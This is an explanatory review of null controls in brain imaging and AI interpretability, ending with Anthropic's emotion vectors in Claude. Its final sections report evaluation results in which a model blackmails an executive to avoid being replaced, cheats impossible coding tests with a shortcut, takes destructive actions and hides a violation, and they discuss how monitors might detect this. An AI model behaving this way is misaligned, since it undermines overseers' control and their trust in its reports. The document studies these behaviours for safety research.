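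Jamaa and colleagues later got less encouraging results in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks in Language Models* (2025). They used contrasts to select units for theory of mind and mathematics in 11 language models and five models that also take images, then removed those units and measured the effect on standard tests of both abilities. Removing the units that responded least to a contrast sometimes lowered scores more than removing those that responded most. Removing units selected for mathematics often lowered theory-of-mind scores more than removing units selected for theory of mind. In these models, how strongly a unit responded to stories about beliefs was a poor guide to whether removing it would impair the model's answers to questions about beliefs.

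## Control experiments with nothing to find

A result supports a name only if it would have come out differently without the thing named. Researchers can check this with a *null control*, in which they apply the same method to something that cannot contain what they are looking for. Suppose brain scans show a region that is more active when people look at faces than when they look at houses. A researcher could shuffle all the pictures, split them into two arbitrary groups, and run the same comparison between those groups. If such regions turn up as readily as before, the original result is no evidence for a face area.

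According to Science News' *Trawling the brain*, S.K.Z. Ihnen and colleagues compared men and women during language tasks in 2008 and found differences in activity in 13 brain regions. When they mixed the men and women into random groups, they found differences in 14.

### The dead salmon

The best-known null control began as a scanner test. Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* recounts that the psychologist Craig Bennett and his colleagues wanted an object with several kinds of tissue, and tried a pumpkin and a hen before buying a whole salmon. They ran their whole experiment on the salmon, then set the data aside until one of them needed an example of bad analysis for a seminar.

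Bennett, Baird and colleagues published the result in 2010 as *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*. They showed the dead fish 48 photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge what the people were feeling. The photographs came in ten-second blocks separated by twelve seconds of rest. The researchers then looked for voxels more active during the photographs than during rest, using a threshold that a voxel with no real effect has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing. They found a cluster of such voxels in the salmon's brain cavity and a smaller one in its spinal column.

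A full scan can contain 130,000 voxels, so about 130 would pass that threshold by chance. One common correction keeps the chance of *any* false positive in the whole scan below a chosen level, such as 5%. Another common but more lenient correction limits the expected share of false positives among the voxels that pass. With either correction, the salmon had no active voxels, even when Bennett and colleagues relaxed the level to 25%.

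These corrections were already in every major software package, but many researchers didn't use them. By Bennett and colleagues' count, 143 of 490 studies in five journals in 2008, or 29%, were uncorrected. Yeung (2018), in *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies*, found only 17 uncorrected studies among 388 from 2017, or 4.4%. It is hard to say how large the improvement was, because three earlier surveys of studies from 2007 to 2012 had put the uncorrected share at 41%, 19% and 6%, depending on which journals they covered. The 41% figure is probably the fairest comparison, since Yeung chose studies in much the same way as that survey. The salmon study may have contributed to the improvement, but journals also issued guidelines on thresholds in 2016.

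The corrected analysis of the salmon scan gave the right answer, and Scientific American rejects some people's claim that the salmon proves brain scans are worthless. But correction hides weak effects that are real. In *Go Figure*, Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) recommend showing the results below the threshold in fainter colours instead of leaving them out. A blob that survives correction is unlikely to be noise, but it could still have the wrong name.

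### False clusters in resting people

Most researchers who correct their results test clusters of voxels rather than single voxels. They apply a fairly lenient threshold to each voxel, then test whether the neighbouring voxels that pass form a larger cluster than chance would produce. The result depends on how strongly noise is correlated between neighbouring voxels, because smooth noise forms large clusters even without a real signal.

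In *Cluster failure* (2016), Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson tested how often brain-scan software finds activity when there is none. They took scans of 499 healthy people at rest and ran about three million group analyses, treating the scans as if the people had been doing a task on a made-up schedule. At the usual 5% level, about 5% of the analyses should have found a cluster of activity, but with some common settings up to 70% did. The software used a simple model of noise, in which large clusters are rarer than they are in real noise.

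The problem was worst when the first threshold was lenient. According to Yeung, *Cluster failure* recommended setting it at 0.001 or stricter, or using a permutation method, which estimates chance from reshuffled data instead of an assumed pattern. Testing voxels individually was already safe. Of the 270 studies from 2017 that tested clusters, 142 (53%) used a first threshold more lenient than 0.001 or didn't report one, down from about 61% in an earlier survey. Yeung searched for studies in July 2017, a year after *Cluster failure* came out, so many of them were probably under way before it appeared.

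### Circular correlations

Researchers can also exaggerate an effect by measuring it with the same data they used to find it. *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009) reported that many studies found correlations above 0.8 between brain activity and personality measures, which is higher than the measures should allow. If people answer a questionnaire a little differently each time, its scores can't correlate perfectly with anything. The highest correlation to expect between two measures is the square root of the product of their reliabilities, so reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7 give a ceiling of √0.56 ≈ 0.75.

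Vul and colleagues asked the researchers who wrote 55 such articles how they had calculated their correlations. More than half had computed a correlation for every voxel, kept the voxels that passed a threshold, and reported the average correlation for those.

This procedure can produce a strong correlation from pure noise. In a group of 16 people, a voxel that has nothing to do with anxiety still has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of correlating with it above 0.8. A human brain fills about 60,000 voxels, so around six will pass that threshold by chance. A researcher who selects those six and averages them will report a correlation above 0.8 where there is none. If the same people were scanned again, the correlation in those six voxels would fall to about zero.

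In *Commentary on Vul et al.*, Nichols and Poline (2009) thought the argument was overstated and objected to the demand that authors retract or restate their results. They wrote that the need to account for multiple tests was already familiar. They were right that circularity does not make a finding false. If the voxels passed a properly corrected test, there is good evidence of some correlation, and only its reported size is too high. Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing voxels with one half of the data and measuring the correlation in the other half, much as Kanwisher and colleagues did with the face area.

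### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

A language model with random weights is interpretability's closest equivalent to a dead salmon, because it has learned nothing and its output is gibberish. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on such models and on their trained counterparts. (A transformer is the type of network behind current language models.) They used models from the Pythia family with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

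A language model labelled 100 features for each autoencoder. To score a label, the researchers marked words in a passage and asked the language model whether these were the words that activated the feature. The scores for the trained and random versions of the largest Pythia model overlapped.

Random networks do well because they keep much of the structure of the text. A model turns each word into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that it passes to the first layer. Even if the numbers are random, "butter" gets the same list every time it occurs, and the random layers then treat that list in much the same way each time. Suppose that the activations before some layer are z₁d₁ + z₂d₂, where d₁ is the direction for "butter" and d₂ the direction for "sugar". Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

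W(z₁d₁ + z₂d₂) = z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂)

The directions have changed but the strengths z₁ and z₂ have not, so an autoencoder can still find a "butter" feature. Real layers do more than multiply by a matrix, and in small simulations Heap and colleagues found signs that random layers may even make activations easier to describe with a few features.

In a further control, every occurrence of every word got a fresh list of random numbers, so the numbers for "butter" in one sentence were unrelated to those in the next. The labels then scored close to guessing, which confirmed that consistent embeddings matter.

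The label "butter" on a feature in a random network is correct as a description of inputs, because the feature is active on "butter" and on little else. But the network has learned nothing about butter, and the feature does nothing useful with it. Likewise, a good score for a feature labelled "deception" in a trained model doesn't show that the model has learned about deception or uses the feature, since a random model could have a feature for the word "lied" that scores just as well.

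Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the scores didn't reflect. They measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. A feature active only on "butter" has a spread of 0 bits, and one equally active on eight words has a spread of 3 bits. In trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, as it should if later layers represent more abstract properties. In random models it stayed low, and most features seemed to respond to only one word or a few.

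Developers of sparse autoencoders had already run this control. Bricken and colleagues reported in 2023 that interpretability scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one. Heap and colleagues agree that random versions of their smallest models scored relatively low, but the gap between trained and random versions narrowed as the models grew. They also cite a chess study by Karvonen and colleagues, in which sparse autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained network than from a random one. Random weights may have done worse there because no single symbol in the record of a game marks a knight fork, where one knight attacks two pieces at once, the way the word "butter" marks butter. Heap and colleagues do not conclude that sparse autoencoders fail on trained models, and several of them have developed new kinds of sparse autoencoder.

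### Choosing what to randomise

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes making such comparisons routine, and turns them into a statistical test. A researcher applies a method to the trained network and to a number of randomised copies, and calculates

p = (1 + copies that score at least as well) / (1 + copies)

If none of 100 copies does as well as the trained network, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty copies are enough to get below 0.05.

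The paper tries this on *probes*, small classifiers trained to read a property from a model's activations. One probe classified film reviews as positive or negative from the activations of BERT, an older language model. It did much better than guessing at every layer. But it did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 random versions of BERT, although its advantage grew in later layers. Reviews contain words like "awful" and "wonderful", so a probe can do fairly well on any network whose activations preserve information about the words. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, the trained model beat the random ones only in its middle layers.

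Another probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in a small Pythia model. This time the random copies kept the trained embeddings and had random weights only in the layers after them. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and after all the random layers the probe still recovered about 38%. The trained layers did clearly better by the end, so they had added something to the embeddings. But the embeddings were also a product of training, and this control includes whatever they contain in the baseline. It therefore tests what the layers learned about geography, and testing what the whole model learned would require randomising the embeddings too.

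| Control | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | Everything the model learned | The words of the text |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | What the layers learned | The words, and what the embeddings learned about them |
| New random embedding at each occurrence | Any consistent link between a word and its activations | Trained layers working on noise |
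| Shuffled answers, such as random "positive" and "negative" tags | The link between text and property | The whole trained model |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls beating a random network a low bar. It mainly argues that even when a result passes this test, several incompatible explanations may fit the evidence equally well. For example, many different probes can fit the same activations. Experiments that change the network have a related problem when several pathways can each produce the same behaviour, as with the backup heads in GPT-2. More data of the same kind will not decide between such explanations. Researchers have to restrict the explanations they allow or find an intervention for which the explanations predict different results. If they can do neither, the paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit.

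### Random directions in the dictionary

A researcher can also leave the language model unchanged and randomise the autoencoder. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, but first they ran a test on artificial data. They created 3,200 "true" features, each a random direction in a space of 100 dimensions, and added together about 20 at a time to make artificial activations. They then trained four types of sparse autoencoder on these activations. Because they knew the true features, they could check how many each autoencoder's dictionary contained.

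When some features were much more common than others, all four types of dictionary reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The features they found were almost exclusively the most common ones. By a rough calculation, the most common 9% of features account for nearly 60% of all feature activity in this set-up, so a dictionary can reproduce most of the data without the rare ones.

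That explanation does not work for a simpler version in which every feature was equally common. The same three types still reproduced about 67% of the variation, but one of them found only 3 of the 3,200 features, while TopK found 99.9%. Good reconstruction is therefore possible whether a method finds almost all of the features or almost none. Unlike these features, real ones also tend to occur together, which Korznikov and colleagues expect to make them harder to recover.

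Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B the researchers compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions that had random parts. Some of their main results were:

| Score | What it measures | Fully trained | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Share of the variation in activations that the dictionary reproduces | 0.85 | 0.79 |
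| Interpretability | How often a judge with the label can tell active from inactive passages | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | How accurately a single feature identifies a concept, such as positive sentiment | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | How well swapping features changes one fact and preserves others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

To test causal editing, the researchers replace some of the feature strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". Ideally, the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The score averages success at changing the first fact and preserving the second.

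The close results for reconstruction and editing come from a baseline that was only partly random. Each direction starts at random and can move during training, as long as its cosine similarity to the starting direction stays at 0.8 or more. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) A direction at this limit is a mixture of 0.8 of the random start and 0.6 of a part added by training. If the added part points along a real feature, the direction has a similarity of 0.6 to that feature, whereas two random directions in a model of this size typically have a similarity of about 0.02. These dictionaries could therefore have learned a good deal. Korznikov and colleagues chose this baseline because they had noticed that ordinary training also leaves directions close to where they started.

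With the directions completely fixed, reconstruction fell to 0.58 and editing to between 0.57 and 0.62, so both scores reflect some of what training contributes. Sparse probing did not, since fixed random directions scored 0.70 at one setting, the same as the fully trained version. The test uses whichever of the Gemma dictionary's 73,728 features best separates, say, positive from negative reviews, and with so many to choose from, one will usually do fairly well.

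The interpretability score favours broad labels because it is a form of detection scoring that uses random inactive passages. Using near misses instead of random passages might have separated the trained features from the baseline. About 30% of the features scored above 0.7 even when the researchers set the rule for computing each feature's strength at random and kept it fixed, so that training could change little more than the threshold. A random direction is bound to lie closer to some kinds of text than to others, and the passages furthest along it may well share a theme.

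Korznikov and colleagues, who had earlier proposed their own type of sparse autoencoder, describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate these methods, not as a verdict on sparse autoencoders. They say a new design that clearly beats the baselines would have stronger evidence in its favour.

### Descriptions without the activations

Instead of a dictionary, some methods use a second language model, the *verbaliser*, to describe the first model's activations in words. The researcher inserts these activations into the verbaliser and asks it a question about them. In *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) ran a control in which they gave the verbaliser the original text but no activations.

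One experiment tested two methods in which a verbaliser, a second model, answers questions from the first model's activations, such as which currency a country uses. With Llama 3.1 8B, LIT, which trains the verbaliser, answered 64% correctly, and Patchscopes, which needs no training, answered 38%. The same model given only the text also got 64%. With Ministral 8B, LIT got 61%, Patchscopes 27%, and the model given only the text 68%. If a verbaliser can tell from the activations that the text was about the United States, it can supply "dollar" from its own knowledge, so its answer need not reveal anything the first model knew.

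To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues trained the first model on biographies of invented people with invented favourite foods, drinks and sports. The verbaliser had never seen these biographies, and both methods scored zero on every question. In another version, the researchers used real foods and sports but shuffled them among the people so that the pairings no longer fitted the stereotypes suggested by the names. The verbaliser's answers matched the stereotypes better than the facts the first model had learned.

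The missing information was at least partly in the activations. In a simplified test with up to ten possible answers per question, a probe chose correctly 25% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The verbaliser scored zero, even after training on the same invented facts. This comparison favours the probe, which only had to choose from a list, while the verbaliser had to produce the answer. The tests also cover only two methods and two fairly small models. Other verbalisers may do better, but questions about currencies cannot test this, because a verbaliser can answer them without using the first model's activations.

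## Emotion names in the brain and in Claude

Neuroscientists have argued for decades about whether fear, disgust and the other emotions each have their own place in the brain. In April 2026, researchers at Anthropic described directions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 171 emotion words, and that month a critic objected that the words might be wrong. In both cases, researchers started with ordinary emotion words and looked for something that matched each one, so the evidence for the names can be compared closely.

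### Fear and the amygdala

The amygdala, an almond-sized cluster of nerve cells deep in each temporal lobe, is the best candidate for a brain region devoted to a single emotion, fear. In the 1930s Heinrich Klüver and Paul Bucy removed the temporal lobes of monkeys, which then calmly approached snakes and other things monkeys normally fear. Later experimenters got a similar effect by removing the amygdala alone. Joseph LeDoux and others worked out much of the fear circuit in rats. A rat that hears a tone just before a shock soon freezes at the tone alone, but a rat with a damaged amygdala does not.

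The best-known human evidence comes from S.M., a woman who lost both amygdalae to a rare genetic disease. In 1994 Ralph Adolphs and colleagues reported that she had trouble recognising fear in photographs of faces. In 2011 Justin Feinstein and colleagues took her to an exotic pet shop and a haunted house and showed her horror films, and she reported hardly any fear.

Other experiments narrowed the claim. In 2005 Adolphs and colleagues found that S.M. hardly looked at people's eyes, where fear shows most clearly. When they told her to look at the eyes, she recognised fear normally. In 2013 Feinstein and colleagues asked S.M. and two other patients with the same damage to inhale air rich in carbon dioxide, which makes people feel they are suffocating. All three panicked. People without an amygdala can be terrified, at least by a threat from inside the body, so "fear" is too broad a name for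 what S.M. had lost.

LeDoux came to dislike the name for a different reason. Freezing is a behaviour, and the experiments don't show what the rats feel. In *Coming to terms with fear* (2014), he recommended keeping "fear" for the conscious feeling and describing the amygdala's circuits as detecting and responding to threats. His findings about the circuits stood, but he thought the everyday word had led people to believe he had found the source of the feeling.

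### One region for each emotion

The insula, a fold of cortex hidden between the frontal and temporal lobes, became known as a disgust region in much the same way. In 1997 Mary Phillips and colleagues found it was active when people looked at disgusted faces. Three years later Andrew Calder and colleagues described a man with damage to the insula and nearby structures who was bad at recognising disgust in other people and seemed to feel less of it himself. But the insula is also active when people taste food, feel pain, notice their own heartbeat or do something difficult, so activity there is poor evidence that someone is disgusted.

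By 2012 researchers had assigned fear to the amygdala, disgust to the insula, anger to the cortex just above the eyes, and sadness to part of the cingulate. That year Kristen Lindquist and colleagues tested this map in *The brain basis of emotion*, which pooled brain-scanning studies of people feeling an emotion or perceiving someone else's. If the map were right, each region would be active in studies of its own emotion and inactive in studies of the others. They found little evidence that any region met both conditions. The amygdala, for instance, was active in studies of several emotions, and they suggested that it responds to whatever is important or uncertain.

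They favoured a rival view, *psychological construction*, which Lisa Feldman Barrett, one of the team, had done much to develop. According to this view, general processes combine to produce each episode of fear, and no part of the brain is specific to fear. Some of these processes register how pleasant or unpleasant the body's state is (its *valence*) and how intense it is (its *arousal*). Others use memory and learned concepts to interpret that state, so that a racing heart becomes fear on a cliff edge and excitement at a concert.

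Those who believe in distinct emotion circuits had several replies. In a commentary published with the meta-analysis, the philosopher Andrea Scarantino argued that an emotion could have its own circuit without having its own region, since one region may belong to several circuits. Jaak Panksepp had long cited experiments in which electrically stimulating small, deep parts of an animal's brain produces rage or flight, and complained that scanners are bad at detecting activity there. Scanners also combine the activity of neighbouring cells. In monkeys, Joseph Paton and colleagues found that some amygdala cells respond to signs of a reward and others to signs of an unpleasant puff of air, but a scan would show activity in the amygdala either way.

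In 2015 Tor Wager and colleagues, including Barrett, trained a statistical model on the activity reported in 148 studies. It correctly identified which of five emotions a study was about 66% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Like Haxby and colleagues' work on faces and shoes, the model relied on patterns spread across many regions. Barrett doesn't take such patterns as evidence for a fear circuit, because a pattern typical of fear studies may not occur in any frightened person, just as no family has the average 1.9 children. The model may also be responding to the snakes and screaming faces that laboratories use to evoke fear, rather than to fear itself. The evidence has mostly gone against the idea that each emotion has a single region, but fear may still have its own circuit spread over several regions.

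### How Anthropic extracted the emotion vectors

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) started with a list of 171 emotion words, including "afraid", "blissful", "desperate" and "smug". For each word, they had Claude write one-paragraph stories about a character who feels that emotion, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics, such as a tenant receiving an eviction notice. This made 205,200 stories in total. They told Claude not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, and to convey the emotion through the character's actions, bodily sensations, speech and thoughts, and through the situation.

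The researchers then ran the stories through Claude and recorded its activations, mostly using a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. They averaged the activations over each story, leaving out the first 49 tokens (words or pieces of words) because the emotion might not be clear yet. Then they averaged over all the stories for one emotion and subtracted the average for all the emotions:

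v(afraid) = m(afraid) − m(all)

The result is the *emotion vector* for "afraid". With three emotions and only two activations, the calculation might look like this:

| Stories | Average activations | After subtracting the overall average of (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Afraid | (5, 3) | (2, −1) |
| Calm | (1, 3) | (−2, −1) |
| Joyful | (3, 6) | (0, 2) |

Finally, they recorded activations on emotionally neutral conversations, found the directions that account for half of the variation in those activations, and removed those directions from every emotion vector.

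### The resemblance to a brain-scan contrast

This is the same subtraction that produces a blob on a brain scan, but with 171 conditions instead of two. It removes whatever all the emotional stories have in common, and each word's vector depends on which other words are on the list. If the example had included only "afraid" and "joyful", the overall average would be (4, 4.5), and the vector for "afraid" would be (1, −1.5) instead of (2, −1). Dropping one word from a list of 171 makes little difference, but a list that also covered states such as hunger and seasickness might give noticeably different vectors.

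A sparse autoencoder finds directions first, and researchers name them afterwards. Some of these directions may have no obvious name, which is a sign that the researchers' vocabulary doesn't fit. The subtraction, by contrast, produces a direction for every word on the list, and would produce one for "owns a bicycle" given enough stories about people who own bicycles. The existence of a vector for "desperate" is therefore no evidence that desperation is one of the categories the model uses. Sofroniew and colleagues accept that the method would work for many other concepts, and they do not claim that emotions are special.

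Choosing the words first does have an advantage, because the names can then be tested on new text. Sofroniew and colleagues fixed their names before they looked at any new text, unlike someone who labels a dictionary feature from its top passages. They ran the model on a large collection of documents and found that the passages with the strongest activity for each vector illustrated the emotion it was named after. They also calculated which words each vector makes more likely, such as "urgent" and "bankrupt" for "desperate", and "grief" and "lonely" for "sad".

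Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the procedure with 205,200 new stories by Claude on a version of Google's Gemma 2 27B that had not been trained as an assistant. For 90 of the 171 vectors, the strongest activation in 25 million tokens was on a number, a punctuation mark, a blank space or a function word. Random directions peaked on such tokens even more often, so this is partly a general property of extreme values. The surrounding passages usually suited the emotion, but most of the top passages for "desperate" and "surprised" had no relevant emotional content, including a patent for a combustion engine that appeared for both.

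The top passages also overlapped. "Frightened" and "scared" shared 19 of their top 20, which is reasonable for near-synonyms. But 16 vectors for kinds of fear had only 72 different peaks among their 320 top passages, and Hollowell concludes that at this extreme they behave like a single detector for racing hearts. Many labels seem to share one pattern of extreme activity, although the vectors differ in direction. This is the reverse of McCann's finding that 101 features shared one label.

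### Emotions or vocabulary

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, doubted that the ban on emotion words could show, as intended, that the vectors stand for emotions and not just for words. A story about grief will probably mention funerals, tears and empty chairs even if it never uses the word "grief", and these words tend to occur together in other texts too.

Barenholtz tested this with static word vectors, which assign each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words it usually occurs with. These vectors don't depend on context, and averaging them over a story discards the word order. Anthropic had not released its stories, so Barenholtz used 709 stories about 12 emotions that another language model had written from the same prompt. Using the averages, Barenholtz could identify the right emotion for 41% to 51% of the stories on new topics. Always choosing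 the most common emotion would have been right 11% of the time. Even a direction made only from the vectors of the emotion words was right about 30% of the time.

A method can thus often identify a story's emotion without understanding the story. Claude may still rely on more than vocabulary, and one of Anthropic's tests is much harder to explain by vocabulary alone. A user says that they feel great, have just taken some Tylenol, and no longer have any pain. The researchers changed only the dose, from a safe 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg. The change made no clear difference in the early layers, but in later layers the "terrified" vector was much more active for the larger dose. Barenholtz agrees that averaged word vectors cannot test graded scenarios like this one or address the steering experiments.

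### Valence and arousal in language models

Sofroniew and colleagues next asked whether the vectors are arranged the way emotions are in human psychology. They used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary most, and so on. The first component accounted for 26% of the variation among the 171 vectors and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounted for 15% and separated calm, reflective states from lively or angry ones.

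A 1977 study had collected human ratings for 45 of the words. The first component correlated at 0.81 with the ratings of valence, and the second at 0.66 with the ratings of arousal. Squaring the correlations gives the share of the variation in the ratings that each component accounts for, about 66% for valence and 44% for arousal.

Other researchers have since looked for the same arrangement in open models. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) used only nine stories per emotion but had two different models write them.

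| Study | Model | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Hollowell | Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Gemma 4 E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus 8B | 0.76 | 0.45 |

The last two rows show the best results from any layer and either set of stories, so they slightly overstate how well those models do. The valence result seems robust. The arousal result depends on the stories and the word list. Neither model's correlation with arousal exceeded 0.21 on the stories Apertus wrote. When Hollowell used random sets of 27 emotions instead of all 171, the typical correlation with arousal dropped to 0.43. That drop is one reason Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated.

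The models learned from what people write about emotions, so their vectors would reflect the way people talk about "joy" and "panic" whether or not the brain has a separate circuit for each. The arrangement therefore gives little support to psychological construction, the side of the brain debate that treats valence and arousal as basic ingredients of emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues did not find the arrangement surprising and expected that even simple word embeddings might show it. Hollowell found a correlation of 0.48 with valence but only 0.18 with arousal in Gemma's embeddings, before the first layer.

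### Steering with "desperate" and "calm"

The strongest evidence that the vectors influence Claude's behavior comes from steering. In one experiment, the model chose between pairs of 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping to defraud elderly people. The researchers converted its choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. The more strongly an activity activated the "blissful" vector, the higher its score tended to be, with a correlation of 0.71. For "hostile", the correlation was −0.74. The researchers then steered the model by adding these vectors while it read some of the activities. "Blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across 35 vectors, the original correlations predicted the effect of steering well (r = 0.85).

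These vectors were large, half as long as a typical activation. In two tests of misbehaviour, the researchers used much shorter ones, 5% of the typical length. In the first test, Claude plays an email assistant that learns it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 sometimes blackmailed him. The released version didn't, because it was too likely to notice that the situation was a test. In the second, Claude has to write code that adds up a list of numbers faster than is honestly possible, but it can pass the task's tests with a shortcut that gives wrong answers on other lists.

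| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |

The rate of cheating across seven impossible coding tasks rose from about 5% to about 70% as the researchers moved from strong steering away from "desperate" to strong steering towards it.

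Other vectors had different effects, so not every disturbance makes the model behave badly. Steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both reduced blackmail, so the effect doesn't depend on valence alone. Moderate steering towards "angry" increased blackmail, but with stronger steering the model told the whole company about the affair, so it could no longer threaten to reveal it. Reducing "nervous" increased blackmail, and the model expressed fewer moral reservations. These effects are close to what one would expect from people in those states, and considerably more specific than the change from a margarita to coffee that Ronge and colleagues produced.

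Researchers have also steered much smaller models with emotion vectors. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that all nine models tested, the smallest with 124 million parameters, responded in the expected direction. But the published figures measure the change in the target emotion's activation, which is less informative than a change in how often a model cheats.

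### What "functional emotion" means

Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has *functional emotions*, which they define as "patterns of expression and behavior modeled after humans under the influence of an emotion". They attribute these patterns to Claude's internal representations of emotion concepts. They caution that the mechanisms may be very different from those behind human emotions, and that the term does not mean Claude feels anything. Human emotion also involves hormones, a heartbeat and facial expressions, none of which Claude has.

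Another difference is that human emotions persist. A person who receives terrible news will still be sad while reading a joke a minute later, but the emotion vectors mostly track whichever emotion matters for the next few words, whether it belongs to the user, Claude or a character in a story. The researchers tried to train a classifier to detect a speaker's lasting emotional state even when it was irrelevant to the conversation. The classifier did well on test examples like those in its training data. On ordinary documents, however, the passages it scored highest had little to do with emotion, and the researchers concluded that it had probably learned quirks of the training data. They do not rule out that Claude keeps track of lasting states in some other way, for instance by looking back at earlier text when needed.

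Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, defends calling the model "desperate" on the grounds that the word points to a measurable pattern with demonstrable effects. It also argues that people who refuse to use such words are likely to miss important behaviour. In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?*, the neuroscientist Nicole Rust thinks the definition is legitimate, since we speak of a laptop's memory without supposing that it reminisces. She would still prefer another word, but admits that good ones are hard to find. LeDoux had a similar worry about "fear circuits", but he could offer "threat" as a replacement.

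### The situational-context objection

All this assumes that "desperate" is a good name for what the vector represents. In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026), Hiranya Peiris, a cosmologist at Cambridge, argues that it may not be. The paper suggests that the model may represent situations in terms of how many options remain, whether anyone is watching, or how easy it would be to undo an action. People describe such situations in emotional language. A direction extracted from stories about desperate characters would therefore include part of the model's representation of having no options left, and this part might be what changes the model's behaviour.

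Steering cannot easily rule this out. Suppose the model has a direction for "no options left", and the "desperate" vector has a cosine similarity of 0.6 to it. Adding 10 units of "desperate" would also move the activations 6 units towards "no options left", which might cause all the extra cheating. The Tylenol test is ambiguous in the same way. The user is cheerful, but the larger dose makes the situation more dangerous, so the "terrified" vector might respond to danger rather than fear.

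Peiris's evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a long report on the testing of a later model. It describes three kinds of misbehaviour:

| Behaviour | Findings | Peiris's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive actions during a task | Positive emotion vectors made them more common and negative ones less common | Stories about capable people with a clear plan tend to be positive, whatever the plan is |
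| Cheating after repeated failure | "Desperate" rose as attempts failed and fell once the model found a way out, even a dishonest one | The model went from having no path to having one |
| Hiding a violation | Anthropic reported dictionary features and written descriptions of activations, but no emotion vectors | The relevant representations may be ones that emotion vectors miss |

Peiris sees a tension between the first two rows, because negative emotion protects against one kind of misbehaviour and precedes another. This isn't much of a problem for the functional emotions hypothesis, since people too may be cautious when afraid and reckless when desperate. She anticipates this answer and objects that it makes the hypothesis hard to falsify. Her better evidence is that vectors for personality traits such as perfectionism reduced destructive actions in the same way as vectors for negative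 emotions such as paranoia. Perfectionism isn't an emotion, but it and paranoia might both make the model treat the situation as risky.

Some of her other arguments are weaker. In one episode, vectors for hope and satisfaction rose as the model presented an incorrect proof. She considers this anomalous if the vectors represent emotions, but people are often pleased with proofs that turn out to be wrong. She also argues that if desperation caused the cheating, the steered model should have sounded desperate, but its reasoning about the code was composed. In the blackmail test, however, steering towards "desperate" did make the model's reasoning frantic.

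The original stories controlled for part of the problem. All 171 emotions used the same 100 topics, so there are calm stories about eviction notices as well as desperate ones. But the instructions invited Claude to convey the emotion through the situation, and a natural way to write about a calm tenant is to give them a new flat to move into. Scanning studies that tested emotion mostly by showing faces had a similar flaw, which led the program of Menuet and colleagues to confuse the two. To separate desperation from a lack of options, researchers would need stories that vary them independently:

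| | No options left | Plenty of options |
|---|---|---|
| Desperate | A tenant with nowhere to go begs for another week | A rich collector is frantic to win one more auction |
| Calm | A tenant with nowhere to go quietly packs a bag | A tenant with a new flat waits for the removal van |

Comparing the rows would give a vector for desperation, and comparing the columns would give one for a lack of options. If only the second vector made Claude cheat, Peiris would be right about this case.

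### Running both kinds of probe on the same episodes

Peiris proposes a simpler test that needs no new stories. Anthropic could measure the emotion vectors during the episodes of concealment, and the dictionary features during the episodes of failure and cheating. If features for concealment and strategic manipulation are strongly active while the activation of the emotion vectors doesn't change, a monitor that tracks only desperation or anger would miss this behaviour.

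It would be informative if the "nervous" vector did not rise during concealment, but a rise would not settle much. People who hide something are often nervous, so the vector could rise under either hypothesis. Comparing timing has a similar limit. Peiris suggests that if features for cheating become active before "desperate" rises, or at the same moment, desperation merely accompanies the situation. But desperation and the cheating features could start together and both contribute to cheating, and steering has already shown that adding the "desperate" vector increases cheating.

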